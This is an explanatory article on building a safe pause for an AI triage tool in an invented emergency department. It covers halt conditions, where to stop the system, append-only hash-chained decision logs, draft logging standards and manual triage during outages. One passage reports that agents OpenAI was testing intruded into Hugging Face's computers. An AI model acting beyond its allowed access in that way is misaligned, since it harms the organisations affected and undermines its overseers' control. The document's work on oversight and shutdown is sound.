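A computer that gets no acknowledgement often resends its message, even though the first copy may have arrived. If the chart treats both copies as new, one patient can end up with two entries. The sender can prevent this by giving each suggestion an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. Oracle's *Conditional Create* explains a FHIR feature that supports this approach. The server first searches for a matching entry and creates a new one only if it finds none. This check fails if the sender makes up a new identifier for each attempt. HL7 still classes the feature as being for trial use and does not expect every server to have it.

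Duplicate messages can also distort the log. Under CDS Hooks, the AI may receive more than one message reporting the same acceptance of a card by a nurse. If it counted each message, the hypothetical department's log could show 42 accepted suggestions instead of 41.

The pause command is safer if it names the period it ends, as in "end period 7". If a duplicate is delayed in the network until after the restart, it changes nothing because period 7 is already over. If the command were "raise the number by one", the late duplicate would stop a healthy system.

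### Counting to 54

The halt is complete when the department is in a safe state, but Perez notes that laws and guidelines on stopping AI rarely specify what counts as one. Engineers need a definition that they can test. For the invented department, five conditions would probably do:

- No new patient from the department reaches the model.
- The gate has rejected a test message with the old number.
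- No connected screen shows an unconfirmed suggestion.
- Every registered patient has exactly one status.
- A named nurse has accepted the list of patients for hand triage.

The last condition adapts a rule from Liu and Liu's *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026). They argue that a clinician has taken over from an AI only when she has understood the situation and accepted responsibility for it, so dismissing an alert is not enough.

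At 18:30, the software withdraws 3 suggestions, cancels 2 scorings and marks 3 cases as never submitted. These 8 patients go to hand triage. Adding the 46 patients with confirmed decisions gives 54, which matches the number registered. The check also has to compare names with the registration list, because the total would still be 54 if the software listed one patient twice and lost another.

The most useful measure of a pause is the number of cases without a status, which should be zero. The next most useful is time to halt, measured from when the nurse presses the button until all five conditions hold. Measuring only until the model stops producing suggestions would make almost any system look fast. If old suggestions stay on some screens for ten minutes, a nurse who takes three to five minutes per patient can triage two or three people while still seeing them.

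The hospital should also count late scores. Any that got through the gate are failures. A large number of rejected scores means that the gate works but cancelling scores often fails. Liu and Liu propose measuring the time from an interruption until a clinician accepts responsibility, including for interruptions at random moments. A hospital could do the same in drills, since a pause that works at a quiet hour with everyone warned may go less smoothly at 18:30.

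### How much to stop, and where

A pause can cover one group of patients, one site, one model or everything. A narrow pause leaves more patients with a working tool, but it requires a system that can already tell the groups apart. Perez describes an extreme case from June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Similarly, a hospital could pause triage for breathless patients alone only if staff recorded breathlessness reliably. Nurses would also have to track which patients still had AI support.

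The pause should cover everything the fault affects. If the thresholds for children are wrong, pausing the system for children may be enough. If a new version of the model is faulty, every site that uses it has the problem. The frozen oxygen feed affects every model that reads it, so pausing only the triage model could leave a sepsis alert running on the same stuck value. The charge nurse can pause triage support in her own department, but the IT desk has to find out what else depends on the feed.

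Period numbers have to match these scopes, so each model needs its own number in each department, and separate numbers for any patient groups that staff can pause separately. If a hospital group used one number for everything, a pause in one department would invalidate the scores in progress in all the others.

Where the halt takes effect matters just as much. An *integration engine*, software that passes messages between a hospital's systems, often sits between the record system and the AI. The AI may run in the supplier's data centre, or cloud.

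| Where the halt takes effect | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's record system | New requests, and suggestions on screens if the pause removes them | Scores in progress, and messages on their way |
| Integration engine | Messages that pass through it | Suggestions already on screens, and the model's work on earlier requests |
| Supplier's cloud | The model | Suggestions already on screens, messages on their way, and patient data still flowing to the supplier |

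The record system is usually the best place to start the halt. Under CDS Hooks, it begins every exchange with the AI, so a halt there stops new cases from reaching the AI. HL7 recommends that hospitals keep a list of approved decision-support services, and removing the AI from that list would be one way to halt it. That step alone does not clear the cards already on display.

Stopping the integration engine could release a batch of old scores at the restart, because many engines store messages they can't deliver and send them when the connection reopens. The period number would identify these scores as old. Of the three halts, only the one in the supplier's cloud stops the model itself, which matters if someone has tampered with it. But that halt alone leaves the hospital's screens unchanged.

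### A control that people will use

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. An intervention interrupts an automated system for a limited time and leaves it ready to resume, whereas an emergency stop ends the process and requires a restart.

Herrmann gives the example of an assistant that brakes a truck when it gets too close to the vehicle in front. Cars joining a motorway cut in and set off needless braking, so some drivers switch the assistant off, and some forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and then signal that it was active again.

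Herrmann argues that people avoid emergency stops because stopping disrupts work and restarting is slow. Instead, they let the process run and work around it. In triage, a nurse might quietly ignore the AI all evening, which would protect only her own patients.

The paper offers no data for this claim, and Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of the kind he proposes, which makes the idea hard to test. But part of the claim follows from the charge nurse's arithmetic. Her threshold for pausing was 14% when finding the fault would take an hour. If the fixed burden of a pause grows from half an hour of needless hand triage to three hours, the threshold rises to 31%. Even a nurse with no fear of blame should then leave a doubtful system running more often. An easy restart therefore makes patients safer because nurses can pause a doubtful system more readily.

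Most of Herrmann's requirements carry over to a triage pause. The control should be within easy reach, and everyone affected should be able to see when the interruption begins and ends and who is in charge during it. Users should be able to end the interruption quickly, and the system should document it.

A triage pause should end only when someone decides to end it. A braking assistant paused at a motorway entrance can safely resume by itself once the truck has passed the entrance, but a frozen feed may still be frozen after half an hour. A timer should only remind staff that the AI is still off.

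Herrmann also ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. Interrupting a system takes the least, because the user mainly has to decide when to resume. Changing its data or thresholds takes more, because the user has to foresee the effects. For example, removing the oxygen reading while keeping everything else running could make the model's suggestions worse if it treats a missing reading as a sign of health, and the charge nurse has no way of checking this during a busy shift.

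### When the software has already acted

The emergency department's tool only makes suggestions, but CDS Hooks also lets software return actions that the record system may apply without showing them to anyone. If a hospital allowed this for triage levels, the new level would already be in the chart, and there would be no suggestion to withdraw. *Agents*, programs that carry out several steps by themselves, may also call a patient or book an appointment, and stopping the agent does not undo the call or the booking.

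*Healthcare AI Governance*, an opinion piece by Chase Hughes (2026), argues that hospitals are used to controlling who may see what, but that an agent's danger depends on what it can break. Hughes would ask whether an action is reversible, whether it touched a live record system, and how far its effects spread before a person saw them. Even a booking can be awkward to reverse. If an agent has moved one patient's appointment to next week and given the old slot to somebody else, moving it back takes the slot away from the second patient. Nobody can take back a reassuring phone call, so a nurse has to ring again and hope that the patient answers.

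*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) says that clinicians must be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of AI-influenced decisions. Reversal is often unrealistic for phone calls. Liu and Liu distinguish *reversibility*, whether an action can be undone, from *recoverability*, whether the patient's care can still get back on course, which is a more realistic aim.

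Their example is a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, and who is travelling when a test is due. An agent postpones the test, tells the patient that the last result was fine, and closes the task of contacting him. Each step may be defensible, but closing the task may have removed the only reminder. If the hospital then halts the agent, nobody may be responsible for the test.

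Liu and Liu propose a ledger that lists every obligation an agent's actions have created, with a deadline and a responsible person. An entry stays open until someone verifies that the work is done or cancels it for a recorded clinical reason. They also propose a gate outside the agent that checks each important action against the agent's current permissions. During a halt, the gate would block further postponements and dose changes but still allow authorised contact with the patient and tracking of the overdue test. Turning everything off would also stop the reminders. Liu and Liu have not tested the scheme on patients.

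Agents can also run in several places at once. Perez compares an escalator, which stops at the push of a button, with a process plant, which has to shut down in a fixed order, and a railway, where stopping one train affects others. With agents, several parties share control, and stopping activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. A hospital might stop its telephone agent while a second agent keeps making the bookings the first had requested.

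In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion into its computers without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI took four more days to trace it to agents it had been testing. A hospital's agents are much less likely to break into anything, but staff could face the same difficulty if strange bookings appeared and nobody knew which program had made them. If every booking and call were labelled with the agent's name and period number, staff could identify what to stop. Perez also proposes a legal duty to maintain a stop wherever someone can halt an agent. In a hospital, that could include the telephone system and the appointment book as well as the agent itself.

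## How earlier decisions stay on record

Once the halt in the invented department is complete, each of the 54 patients has a known status. A reviewer will still want to know what the software contributed to the 46 confirmed decisions, and the chart can mislead her. Suppose the nurse accepted level 3 for the breathless man. His chart shows an oxygen saturation of 88% next to that level, and most readers would think the nurse was careless, because the false reading of 97% appears only in the log.

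The chart also changes, because clinicians need the current facts. If a colleague moves the man to level 2 at 18:50, the triage screen may show only the new level. If someone corrects a mistyped blood pressure the next morning, the correction replaces the value that the model used. A reviewer needs the old information. Many record systems keep earlier versions of an entry, but those versions show only what the chart contained.

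### What the log has to contain

The decision log should let someone who was not there reconstruct a decision. For the breathless man, it might contain the following.

| Content | Breathless man (invented example) | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and visit | His record number and the number of today's visit | Nobody can separate two visits in the same week |
| Inputs as the model received them | Oxygen saturation 97%, measured at 16:59 and received at 17:43, and all the other inputs | The false reading leaves no trace |
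| Model and threshold versions | Model 3.2, threshold set 5 | Nobody can tell whether an update changed the result |
| Result | Risk of 6%, so level 3 | Nobody can compare the suggestion with the nurse's decision |
| Display | "Level 3, oxygen normal" on triage screen 2 at 17:43 | Nobody can tell what the nurse saw |
| Action | The triage nurse accepted level 3 at 17:45 | An accepted suggestion looks like an ignored one |

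The log should also record when each value was measured, which is easy to forget. With the values alone, a reviewer would see a long run of 97s but could not be sure when the readings stopped updating, since a patient at 16:50 may really have had 97%. With the measurement times, she would see that the last 13 suggestions all used a reading from 16:59. This works only if the data feed passes on the original time instead of stamping old values with the current time. If the software replaces a missing value with a normal one, the log should show both that the value was missing and what replaced it.

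The threshold version matters because thresholds can change while the model stays the same. A risk of 6% gives level 3 when the threshold for level 2 is 10%, but level 2 when the threshold is 5%. The hospital or the supplier also has to keep the old model itself. Otherwise a reviewer can read that model 3.2 calculated 6%, but can't rerun it with the correct oxygen reading to see what it would have suggested.

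ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI logs. The European standards body CEN circulated a version for comment, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which lists the possible parts of an entry: a timestamp, a source identifier, an event-type code, the data themselves and a severity marker. One of its examples of an event type is a user override. A triage log needs to record acceptances just as much as overrides, because a frozen feed causes harm through the suggestions that nurses accept.

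The draft also recommends that entries follow the order of events where that is technically feasible. Timestamps alone can't guarantee this. If a nurse's tablet runs two minutes slow, the log will show her accepting a suggestion before it appeared on her screen. The log should also number its entries from a single counter. Timestamps also need a time zone, because 01:30 happens twice on the night the clocks go back.

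A designer will not think of everything that belongs in the log, since some faults consist of nothing happening. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft of the European standard EN 18229-1, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur. The frozen feed, whose readings stopped changing at 17:00, fits this definition.

### Writing to the log first

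*Write-ahead logging* means that software stores an entry where it will survive a power cut before acting on it. Databases have long used the technique to recover from crashes. In triage, the system must store each suggestion in the log before showing it on a screen.

For each patient, the log first stores the inputs, and then the model calculates a triage level. The log stores this suggested level, and then the screen displays it. After the nurse acts, the log stores her action, and then the chart receives the level. The records that survive a crash depend on when in this sequence it happens.

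| Moment of the crash | What the log still contains | What staff should assume |
|---|---|---|
| Before the log stores the suggestion | Inputs | No nurse saw a suggestion, and the patient needs hand triage |
| After the log stores it, before the screen displays it | Inputs and suggestion | A nurse may have seen it, and the patient needs hand triage |
| After the screen displays it, before the nurse acts | Inputs, suggestion and usually a receipt from the screen | A nurse has probably seen it, and the patient needs hand triage |
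| After the log stores the nurse's action, before the chart receives the level | Everything | The decision stands, and the software still has to deliver it to the chart |

In the second case no nurse has seen the suggestion, but the hospital can't confirm this from the log. The screen sends a receipt after it displays a suggestion, and a crash can destroy the receipt before it reaches the log. Storing the receipt before the display wouldn't help, because a crash could then leave a receipt for a suggestion that never appeared. The hospital has to choose between these errors, and it is safer to treat every stored suggestion as one that a nurse may have seen, because the worst result is an unnecessary check on a patient.

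A nurse's decision can also be lost if the system crashes in the short gap between her tap on "accept" and the moment the log stores it. The screen should say "saved" only after the log has stored her decision, so that if she sees no confirmation, she knows to enter the triage level again. If the button turned green as soon as she tapped it, she could walk away without knowing that the patient had no place in the queue.

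### Keeping the log and the chart in agreement

A confirmed level has to reach both the log and the chart, which often run on different computers from different companies. If the software crashes after writing to only one of them, either the chart holds a level with no explanation in the log, or the log holds a decision that never reached the queue.

The *outbox pattern* prevents a crash from leaving a decision in the log with no message to the chart. In a single database transaction, the software stores the nurse's decision in the log and adds a message for the chart to a list, the outbox. If a crash interrupts the transaction, the database keeps either both entries or neither. A separate program sends each message, waits for the chart to acknowledge it and tries again if no acknowledgement comes. After a crash, it continues with the messages still on the list. Since it may send a message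 twice, every message needs a fixed identifier so that the chart can recognise duplicates.

The chart can then lag behind the log for a while, but no decision disappears between them.

A pause makes the outbox harder to handle. Suppose a nurse accepts a level at 18:29:58, and the message is still in the outbox when the charge nurse pauses the system at 18:30. The gate now rejects anything from the AI that carries the old period number. But this level is a nurse's decision, and the queue depends on it, so the message must go out as her entry, without a period number. Suggestions that no nurse has confirmed should not be sent, but emptying the whole outbox would discard confirmed decisions too. The chart's version check still applies, and a level that arrives after someone else has changed the record should go to a person who can settle the conflict.

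The pattern also works only if the nurse enters her decision in software that shares a database with the log. Under CDS Hooks, she acts in the record system, and the AI receives her decision afterwards. The outbox would then have to be in the record system, which the hospital may not be able to alter. If it can't, the fallback is to compare the two records regularly. At the pause, a program would match the 46 levels in the chart against the 46 actions in the log, patient by patient, and list any differences.

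### Counting the entries

The fictional department's log begins at 14:00. We assume that all 49 suggestions appeared on a screen before the pause and that the chart system returned an acknowledgment for every confirmed level.

| Type of entry (invented example) | Number |
|---|---|
| Model starts scoring a patient | 51 |
| Model produces a suggestion | 49 |
| Screen displays a suggestion | 49 |
| Nurse accepts (41) or overrides (5) | 46 |
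| Chart acknowledges the level | 46 |
| Charge nurse pauses the system | 1 |
| Software withdraws an unconfirmed suggestion | 3 |
| Software cancels a scoring | 2 |
| Software marks a patient as never submitted | 3 |
| Closing entry | 1 |
| Total | 251 |

These numbers must add up. The 49 suggestions are the 46 that nurses confirmed or overrode plus the 3 that the software withdrew. Adding the 2 cancelled scorings gives the 51 that the model started. If the log held 46 actions and 3 withdrawals but only 48 suggestions, an entry would be missing, and the reviewer could identify the patient it belonged to.

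The entry for the pause should name the charge nurse and give the time, her reason, the part of the hospital where she paused the system, and the period of operation that the pause ended. Her reason may be wrong. She might write "odd levels for breathless patients" without suspecting the oxygen feed, but a reviewer can learn what staff noticed first even from a wrong guess.

When the gate rejects the late score at 18:41, the score is recorded as entry 252 and flagged as coming from an earlier period. It never enters the chart, because a doctor who found two triage levels there at midnight might mistake the newer one for a correction.

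### Showing that nobody has changed the log

An *append-only* log accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. If a nurse accepts a suggestion for the wrong patient, the correction is a new entry that points to the mistaken one, and both remain. The database can enforce this rule for ordinary users, but an administrator can usually bypass it, and so can a faulty program with an administrator's rights.

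*Hash chaining* makes such changes visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can find a second text with the same one in any practical amount of time. The log gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

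Here h(i) is the fingerprint of entry number i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose someone changes the 97% in entry 180 to 88% so that the software looks better. A checker who recalculates the chain gets an h(180) that doesn't match the stored one. If someone deletes entry 180, the check fails at entry 181, because its fingerprint depends on the missing one.

Checking the chain does not reveal whether entries are missing from its end. If entries 249 to 251 disappear, the first 248 still fit together, and the log looks like that of a quieter afternoon. Worse, an intruder who changes entry 180 can use a computer to recalculate all 72 fingerprints from there to entry 251 in a fraction of a second, and the altered chain will pass the check.

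The closing entry at the pause fixes both problems, provided that part of it is copied somewhere the log's administrators can't change. Once the halt is complete, the software writes entry 251 with the final counts and copies the number 251 and the fingerprint h(251) to, for example, another organisation's server or a printout in the shift's handover folder. A checker then expects 251 entries ending in that fingerprint, so they can detect a log that stops at 248 or a recalculated chain, which would end in a different fingerprint. Later entries, such as the late score, continue the chain until the next copy.

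A sudden power cut leaves no closing entry, so the hospital should also copy the latest number and fingerprint every few minutes during normal operation. At the invented department's pace of about 56 entries an hour, a copy every five minutes leaves roughly the last five entries unprotected. A reviewer can also tell from the missing closing entry that the system crashed.

The chain protects entries whether or not they are correct. It would preserve the false 97% reading, which a reviewer needs to see, but it would also preserve a suggestion that faulty software had stored under the wrong patient's name.

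### Putting the entries into a standard form

A log that only the supplier's software can read becomes useless when the hospital changes supplier. Two record types in the FHIR standard fit most of the entries. An *AuditEvent* records an event, when it happened, which people or programs took part, and whether it succeeded. A *Provenance* record describes where an item in the chart came from.

The breathless man's level 3 would have a Provenance record that names the nurse as its author, lists the triage software as a contributor and points to the suggestion. A doctor who opens his chart could see that the level followed an AI suggestion. The invented department would have 46 such records, including 5 for overrides, because the nurse was shown a suggestion in those cases too. The 3 withdrawn suggestions and 2 cancelled scorings need AuditEvents because they left nothing in the chart for a Provenance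 record to describe, and so do the displays, the pause, the closing entry and the late score. A nurse's action needs both an AuditEvent for what she did and a Provenance record for the resulting level.

HL7 designed AuditEvent mainly for security checks, such as finding out who opened a patient's record, so it has no dedicated fields for an AI model's inputs or thresholds. The entry has to point to a separate document that holds them. HL7's suggested event codes include one for an application that has stopped, but a paused model may still be running behind the gate, and the hospital would need its own code for that. HL7 advises servers to refuse requests to change or delete AuditEvents, which suits an append-only log, but the hospital has to add the hash chain itself.

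### What the draft standards require

Both logging standards were still unfinished in mid-2026. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final-draft stage and that EN 18229-1 had reached the stage at which European standards bodies comment. The German standards body DIN lists the German version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN plans to publish EN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027. The requirements of both standards may change before then. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the EU's AI Act.

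In ISO/IEC 24970, risk determines what a system logs. CEN's 2025 draft requires the technical documentation to justify, as applicable, the criteria for choosing events and the accuracy of any timestamps, and to specify how people control the system. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight (including interventions by users) as triggers for a log entry. When something fails, the log must record the failed operation, any new attempts, the fallback, the escalation and the steps to recovery. In the invented department, the log would record the stalled scores, the software's attempts to repeat them, hand triage, the call to the IT desk and the restart.

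The draft standard EN 18229-1 would require systems to record events automatically throughout their life cycle, partly to help deployers such as hospitals monitor them in use. But its explanation of *traceability* is narrower than what a hospital needs after a pause. It states that, under the AI Act, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The triage model would probably pass that test on the evening of the freeze, because it was the right version and was working as designed on a wrong oxygen reading. A log could meet this definition without showing which patients were affected.

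Neither draft lists stops as a category of event to log, although a pause fits the general definitions in both. ISO/IEC 24970 defines *engagement of control* as the process in which an authorised person or other agent takes over parts of a system's controls, such as a switch. The charge nurse does more or less that at 18:30. EN 18229-1 counts a change in the AI system's state as an event, and going from running to paused is clearly such a change. The closest explicit rule covers AI systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. According to VDE, the logs of these systems must show exactly when each use began and ended. Triage tools have no such rule, so whether their logs record a pause in useful detail depends largely on how the provider assesses the risks. A hospital that wants the log to include the name, reason, scope and final counts should write them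 into the contract.

### The price of a careful log

Every durable write makes the nurse wait a little. If a write takes 10 milliseconds (an invented but plausible figure), the two writes before a suggestion appears add 20 milliseconds, or 4% of the half-second response time that HL7 recommends. Copying each entry to a second building before showing the suggestion would take longer, but it would also protect the log against a fire or a failed disk. The extra wait hardly matters in triage, where the nurse needs minutes for each patient.

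A log of numbers also needs little storage. With five entries per patient and 12 patients an hour around the clock, the log grows by 1,440 entries a day. At two kilobytes each, that is about one gigabyte a year. Logging telephone agents takes more space, since a ten-minute call at ordinary telephone quality takes up nearly five megabytes, as much as 2,400 triage entries. CEN's EN 18229-1 draft ties the length of storage to the kind of harm. Where harm would be irreversible, the log has to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take years for a missed diagnosis.

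Privacy is a harder problem, because the log is a second copy of sensitive facts about every patient, kept where clinicians rarely look. Hospitals can limit who reads it. VDE notes that ISO/IEC 24970 allows an outside party access only with the necessary permissions and a guarantee that the log will be stored securely and later deleted. The supplier will often want the log so it can look for a fault, and the hospital can usually replace names with codes first and keep the list that links the two.

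Hash chaining makes it harder for a hospital to delete a patient's data when it has to, since removing an entry breaks the chain. The hospital can keep the personal data outside the chain and store only a hash of it in the chain, so that the data can be deleted without breaking the chain. But a hash can reveal simple facts. There are only five triage levels, so anyone who has the hash of a level could calculate the hashes of all five and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software should mix a long random number into each hash and delete that number along with the data.

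### If the log fails

With write-ahead logging, the triage tool shows the nurse a suggestion only after the log has stored it, so if the log can't store a suggestion, the nurse doesn't see it. The software could carry on without the log, but then nobody could reconstruct the AI's influence, and this would happen when something in the hospital's computers had already gone wrong.

When the log fails, it is usually better to stop a triage tool, because nurses can sort patients without it. If the log failed for two hours a year and 12 patients arrived each hour, nurses would triage 24 patients by hand, a small burden in return for complete records the rest of the time. A spare log on separate equipment would make this even rarer. A hospital might decide differently about software that has no manual substitute.

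Whatever the hospital chooses, the chart must accept the triage level a nurse enters by hand without waiting for the AI's log, even if the log is down.

CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires providers to specify how failures are handled, and gives the example of a log that runs out of memory. This is one of the few failures a hospital can predict, so the software should warn the IT desk long before the space runs out. It should also reserve enough space for a pause entry and a closing entry. Otherwise, a full log would stop the system and leave no space to record the stop.

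### Cutting the power on purpose

A hospital can test a supplier's promise that its log loses nothing. In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately break a system to see how it recovers. They run a copy of the triage system with made-up patients and simulated nurses, while a separate computer records every suggestion shown on a screen and every decision marked there as saved. Then they cut the system off at a random moment, restart it and compare its log with the separate record.

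The main result is the number of lost entries, which are displayed suggestions, or decisions the screen confirmed as saved, that are missing from the log. With write-ahead logging, this number should be zero. Suggestions that are in the log but never reached a screen are harmless, as long as the log doesn't record them as seen by a nurse. To check whether the outbox works, the engineers should also count the levels that appear twice in the chart and those that appear in the chart but not in the log.

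A few tests without a loss prove little. If each cut has a probability p of losing an entry, the probability that n cuts lose nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%. So after 300 clean tests, the engineers can be fairly confident that fewer than one cut in a hundred loses an entry. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 clean tests, which take 50 hours at one a minute.

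Completely random timing would waste most of those hours because the riskiest moments are very short. If the step between storing a suggestion and displaying it takes 20 milliseconds, and a patient arrives every five minutes, a random cut hits that step about once in 15,000 attempts. Engineers should send the made-up patients through much faster than real ones arrive, or deliberately make many of the cuts at each of the four points in the crash table. They still need some random cuts, because deliberate ones test only the weak points somebody has thought of.

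The test result also depends on how testers cut the system off. Ending the program is easy, but the operating system keeps running and may still write out data that the program left in memory. The test then passes, even though a real power cut would have lost those entries. Some disks also report data as saved while it is still in their own temporary memory, and testers can detect this only by cutting the electricity to the test machine.

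The same engineers can test the hash chain in a few minutes by copying the log, deleting the last three entries from the copy and running the checking program on it. If the program reports that the copy is complete, it is not comparing the log with the number and fingerprint stored elsewhere.

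## How staff carry on without the system

The invented department still has 8 patients waiting for a triage level at 18:30, and a complete log does not help them get one. Nurses now have to sort them by hand, along with the 12 new patients who arrive every hour. How well they manage depends mostly on what the hospital arranged before the shift.

### Handing over the unfinished cases

The nurse who accepts the list of unfinished cases needs about five minutes for each patient, so the last of the 8 will wait about 40 minutes. If the list is sorted by arrival time, that last patient could be very sick. Sorting it by the system's withdrawn suggestions would restore the influence that the pause has just removed.

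It is safer for the nurse to start by walking through the waiting room, spending about 30 seconds with each of the 8 patients, and bringing forward anyone who looks seriously ill. That takes four minutes. The 3 patients whom the software had not yet submitted to the model come next, because they may not have had their vital signs taken. The other 5 already have vital signs in the chart and can follow in order of arrival. Nobody knows yet which data are wrong, so the nurse should read each oxygen saturation from the monitor beside the patient and ignore any value filled in by a data feed.

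Patients already in the queue have levels from 1 to 5 on the hospital's ordinary scale. If staff switched to red, amber and green, which might be quicker, they would have to guess whether an amber patient goes before or after a level 3 patient.

Everyone else has to know that the AI is off, and a message on the triage screen doesn't reach the doctor who opens a chart in another room or the nurse who comes on duty at 22:00. The notice should give the time of the pause, the area it covers, the person in charge and the time of the next update. It should also go out by some route other than the hospital's computers. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a guide from the US government's office for health information technology, recommends this for failures of the record system and gives a chain of mobile phone calls as an example.

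### When only the AI is missing

If only the AI stops, the nurse loses its suggestions but still has the chart, the queue on her screen and the laboratory results. If the whole record system fails, she loses all of these at once, and a patient who walks in has no record number to put on a blood sample.

For that larger failure, ONC recommends temporary patient numbers and enough paper forms in each care area to last at least eight hours. The invented department would need 96 triage forms. ONC also recommends a read-only copy of the records, ideally updated at least every hour.

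Staff use a read-only copy heavily while the system is down. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that shut down its information system for about 90 minutes from 2 a.m. During the shutdown, 260 people opened the emergency program for looking up information, and staff issued only 22 prescriptions.

It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has happened. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an unplanned eight-hour failure in a London intensive care unit. Staff had an offline chart that they could open on any networked computer, or print from designated machines if the network went down too. But the network failed only in patches, so it took longer to work out whether the network or the main server was at fault. Triage nurses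 need a simpler test that doesn't depend on finding the cause. A nurse who can't open a chart and save an entry within a minute could switch to paper and let the IT desk find out why.

### What happens when the record fails

The closest evidence on working without a triage AI comes from outages of the whole electronic health record system. In November 2017, a planned 44-hour software update in a Swedish county went wrong, and the record system was down for 96 hours. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019) had already arranged to measure workload in the county's three emergency departments, so their paper, *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, has figures from before, during and after the outage.

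Staff rated their workload from 1 to 6. The share of ratings at 4 or above rose from 28.5% to 38.4% in Linköping and from 22.9% to 41% in Motala. In Norrköping, the department was so stretched that collecting ratings seemed unsafe.

| Department | Substitute for the queue screen | Extra staff | Median stay | Patients per bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Shared spreadsheet | A doctor, a nurse and an enrolled nurse | 3 h 56 min to 4 h 15 min | 0.42 to 0.48 |
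| Norrköping | None | One junior doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min to 4 h 50 min | 0.71 to 1.59 |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor in the daytime, for triage only | 2 h 47 min to 2 h 51 min | 0.45 to 0.47 |

No department had significantly more arrivals per hour than usual, so the crowding in Norrköping came from slower work. Times in Motala stayed steady, and Wretborn and colleagues suspect that measures like its whiteboard and triage doctor helped. But Motala's department is also the smallest, and its compact layout lets staff see most of their patients. Three departments are too few to separate these explanations. The staff had also known about the update for more than a month and had just been using the backup routines, so a failure without warning could be worse.

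Laboratory results slow down too. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) examined a 300-bed hospital on the American East Coast. In 2016, ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, forced a complete shutdown there for about 48 hours. Laboratory time for emergency department tests rose by an average of 20 minutes, or 62%. The time for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, doubled.

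The real delays were probably longer. The paper forms rarely showed when a result reached the doctor, and in interviews staff described waits of several hours. Doctors and nurses also kept ordering the full range of tests, because many didn't realise the laboratory was doing by hand what its machines normally did.

Most of these delays happened because staff lost access to results, orders and the overview of the queue. Staff keep all three when a hospital pauses only the AI, so the figures are best read as a rough upper limit on the delay from such a pause. Neither study measured sorting errors, so the figures can't be used to set an upper limit on those.

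### An outage that lasted for months

NHS 111 is the British telephone line that assesses people with urgent medical problems and directs them to care. In August 2022, attackers broke into Advanced, a company that supplies software to the health service. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, reports that the attackers first logged in on the evening of 2 August and launched ransomware in the early hours of 4 August. Nine products became unavailable to about 658 customers. Three of the nine had escaped the ransomware, but Advanced took them offline as a precaution.

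NHS 111 suffered disruption and delays in getting information, and health services reportedly fell back on paper. Customers waited 18 to 284 days to get their products back, depending on the product. Oxford Health, a group of NHS services, at first treated the outage as a computer incident, then declared an organisation-wide critical incident five days later. Its main patient record was still down in late September. Its chief executive told the board that many staff had worked far beyond their contracted hours.

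The ICO fined Advanced £3,076,320 and acknowledged that it had no evidence of harm to the people whose data were involved. This is weak reassurance about the care patients received, because the ICO was investigating data security and noted that the reliance on paper could have harmed patients.

An eight-hour supply of paper forms would have run out on the first day. An AI pause can also last for weeks if the supplier has to rebuild a model. A hospital that can borrow an extra nurse for an evening may not be able to do so for 284 days.

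### How many nurses a pause needs

All the times in this calculation are assumed. If each patient takes *m* minutes, *n* nurses are doing triage, *a* patients arrive each hour and *B* are already waiting, then

hours to clear the backlog = B / (60n/m − a).

At five minutes per patient, one nurse handles 12 an hour, which only matches the arrival rate, so the backlog of 8 never shrinks. In practice, patients arrive unevenly, and she has no spare time to catch up after a rush. Apart from those she brings forward, every new patient waits about 40 minutes to reach her. By contrast, *Degree of Compliance of Hospital Emergency Departments With the Recommended Standards* reports average triage waits of 4 to 9 minutes, depending on the patient's level, and at every level 90% of patients waited no more than 24 minutes.

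A second nurse raises the capacity to 24 patients an hour, and the two of them clear the backlog in 40 minutes. If they must also recheck the 8 earlier patients with doubtful levels, they need 80 minutes.

| Minutes per patient (assumed) | One nurse, 8 waiting | Two nurses, 8 waiting | Two nurses, 8 waiting and 8 rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 27 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 5 | Never clears | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
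| 6 | Grows by 2 an hour | 60 minutes | 2 hours |

A one-minute difference in how long hand triage takes can determine whether a nurse working alone clears the backlog, but two nurses clear it in every case. A hospital that doesn't know its hand triage time should therefore plan for two.

The second nurse could come from the fast track. If a pause reversed the change in triage levels that the Taylor team measured, the hypothetical department's fast track would get about three patients an hour instead of four. The fourth patient would go to the main treatment area, so that is the wrong place to take a nurse from.

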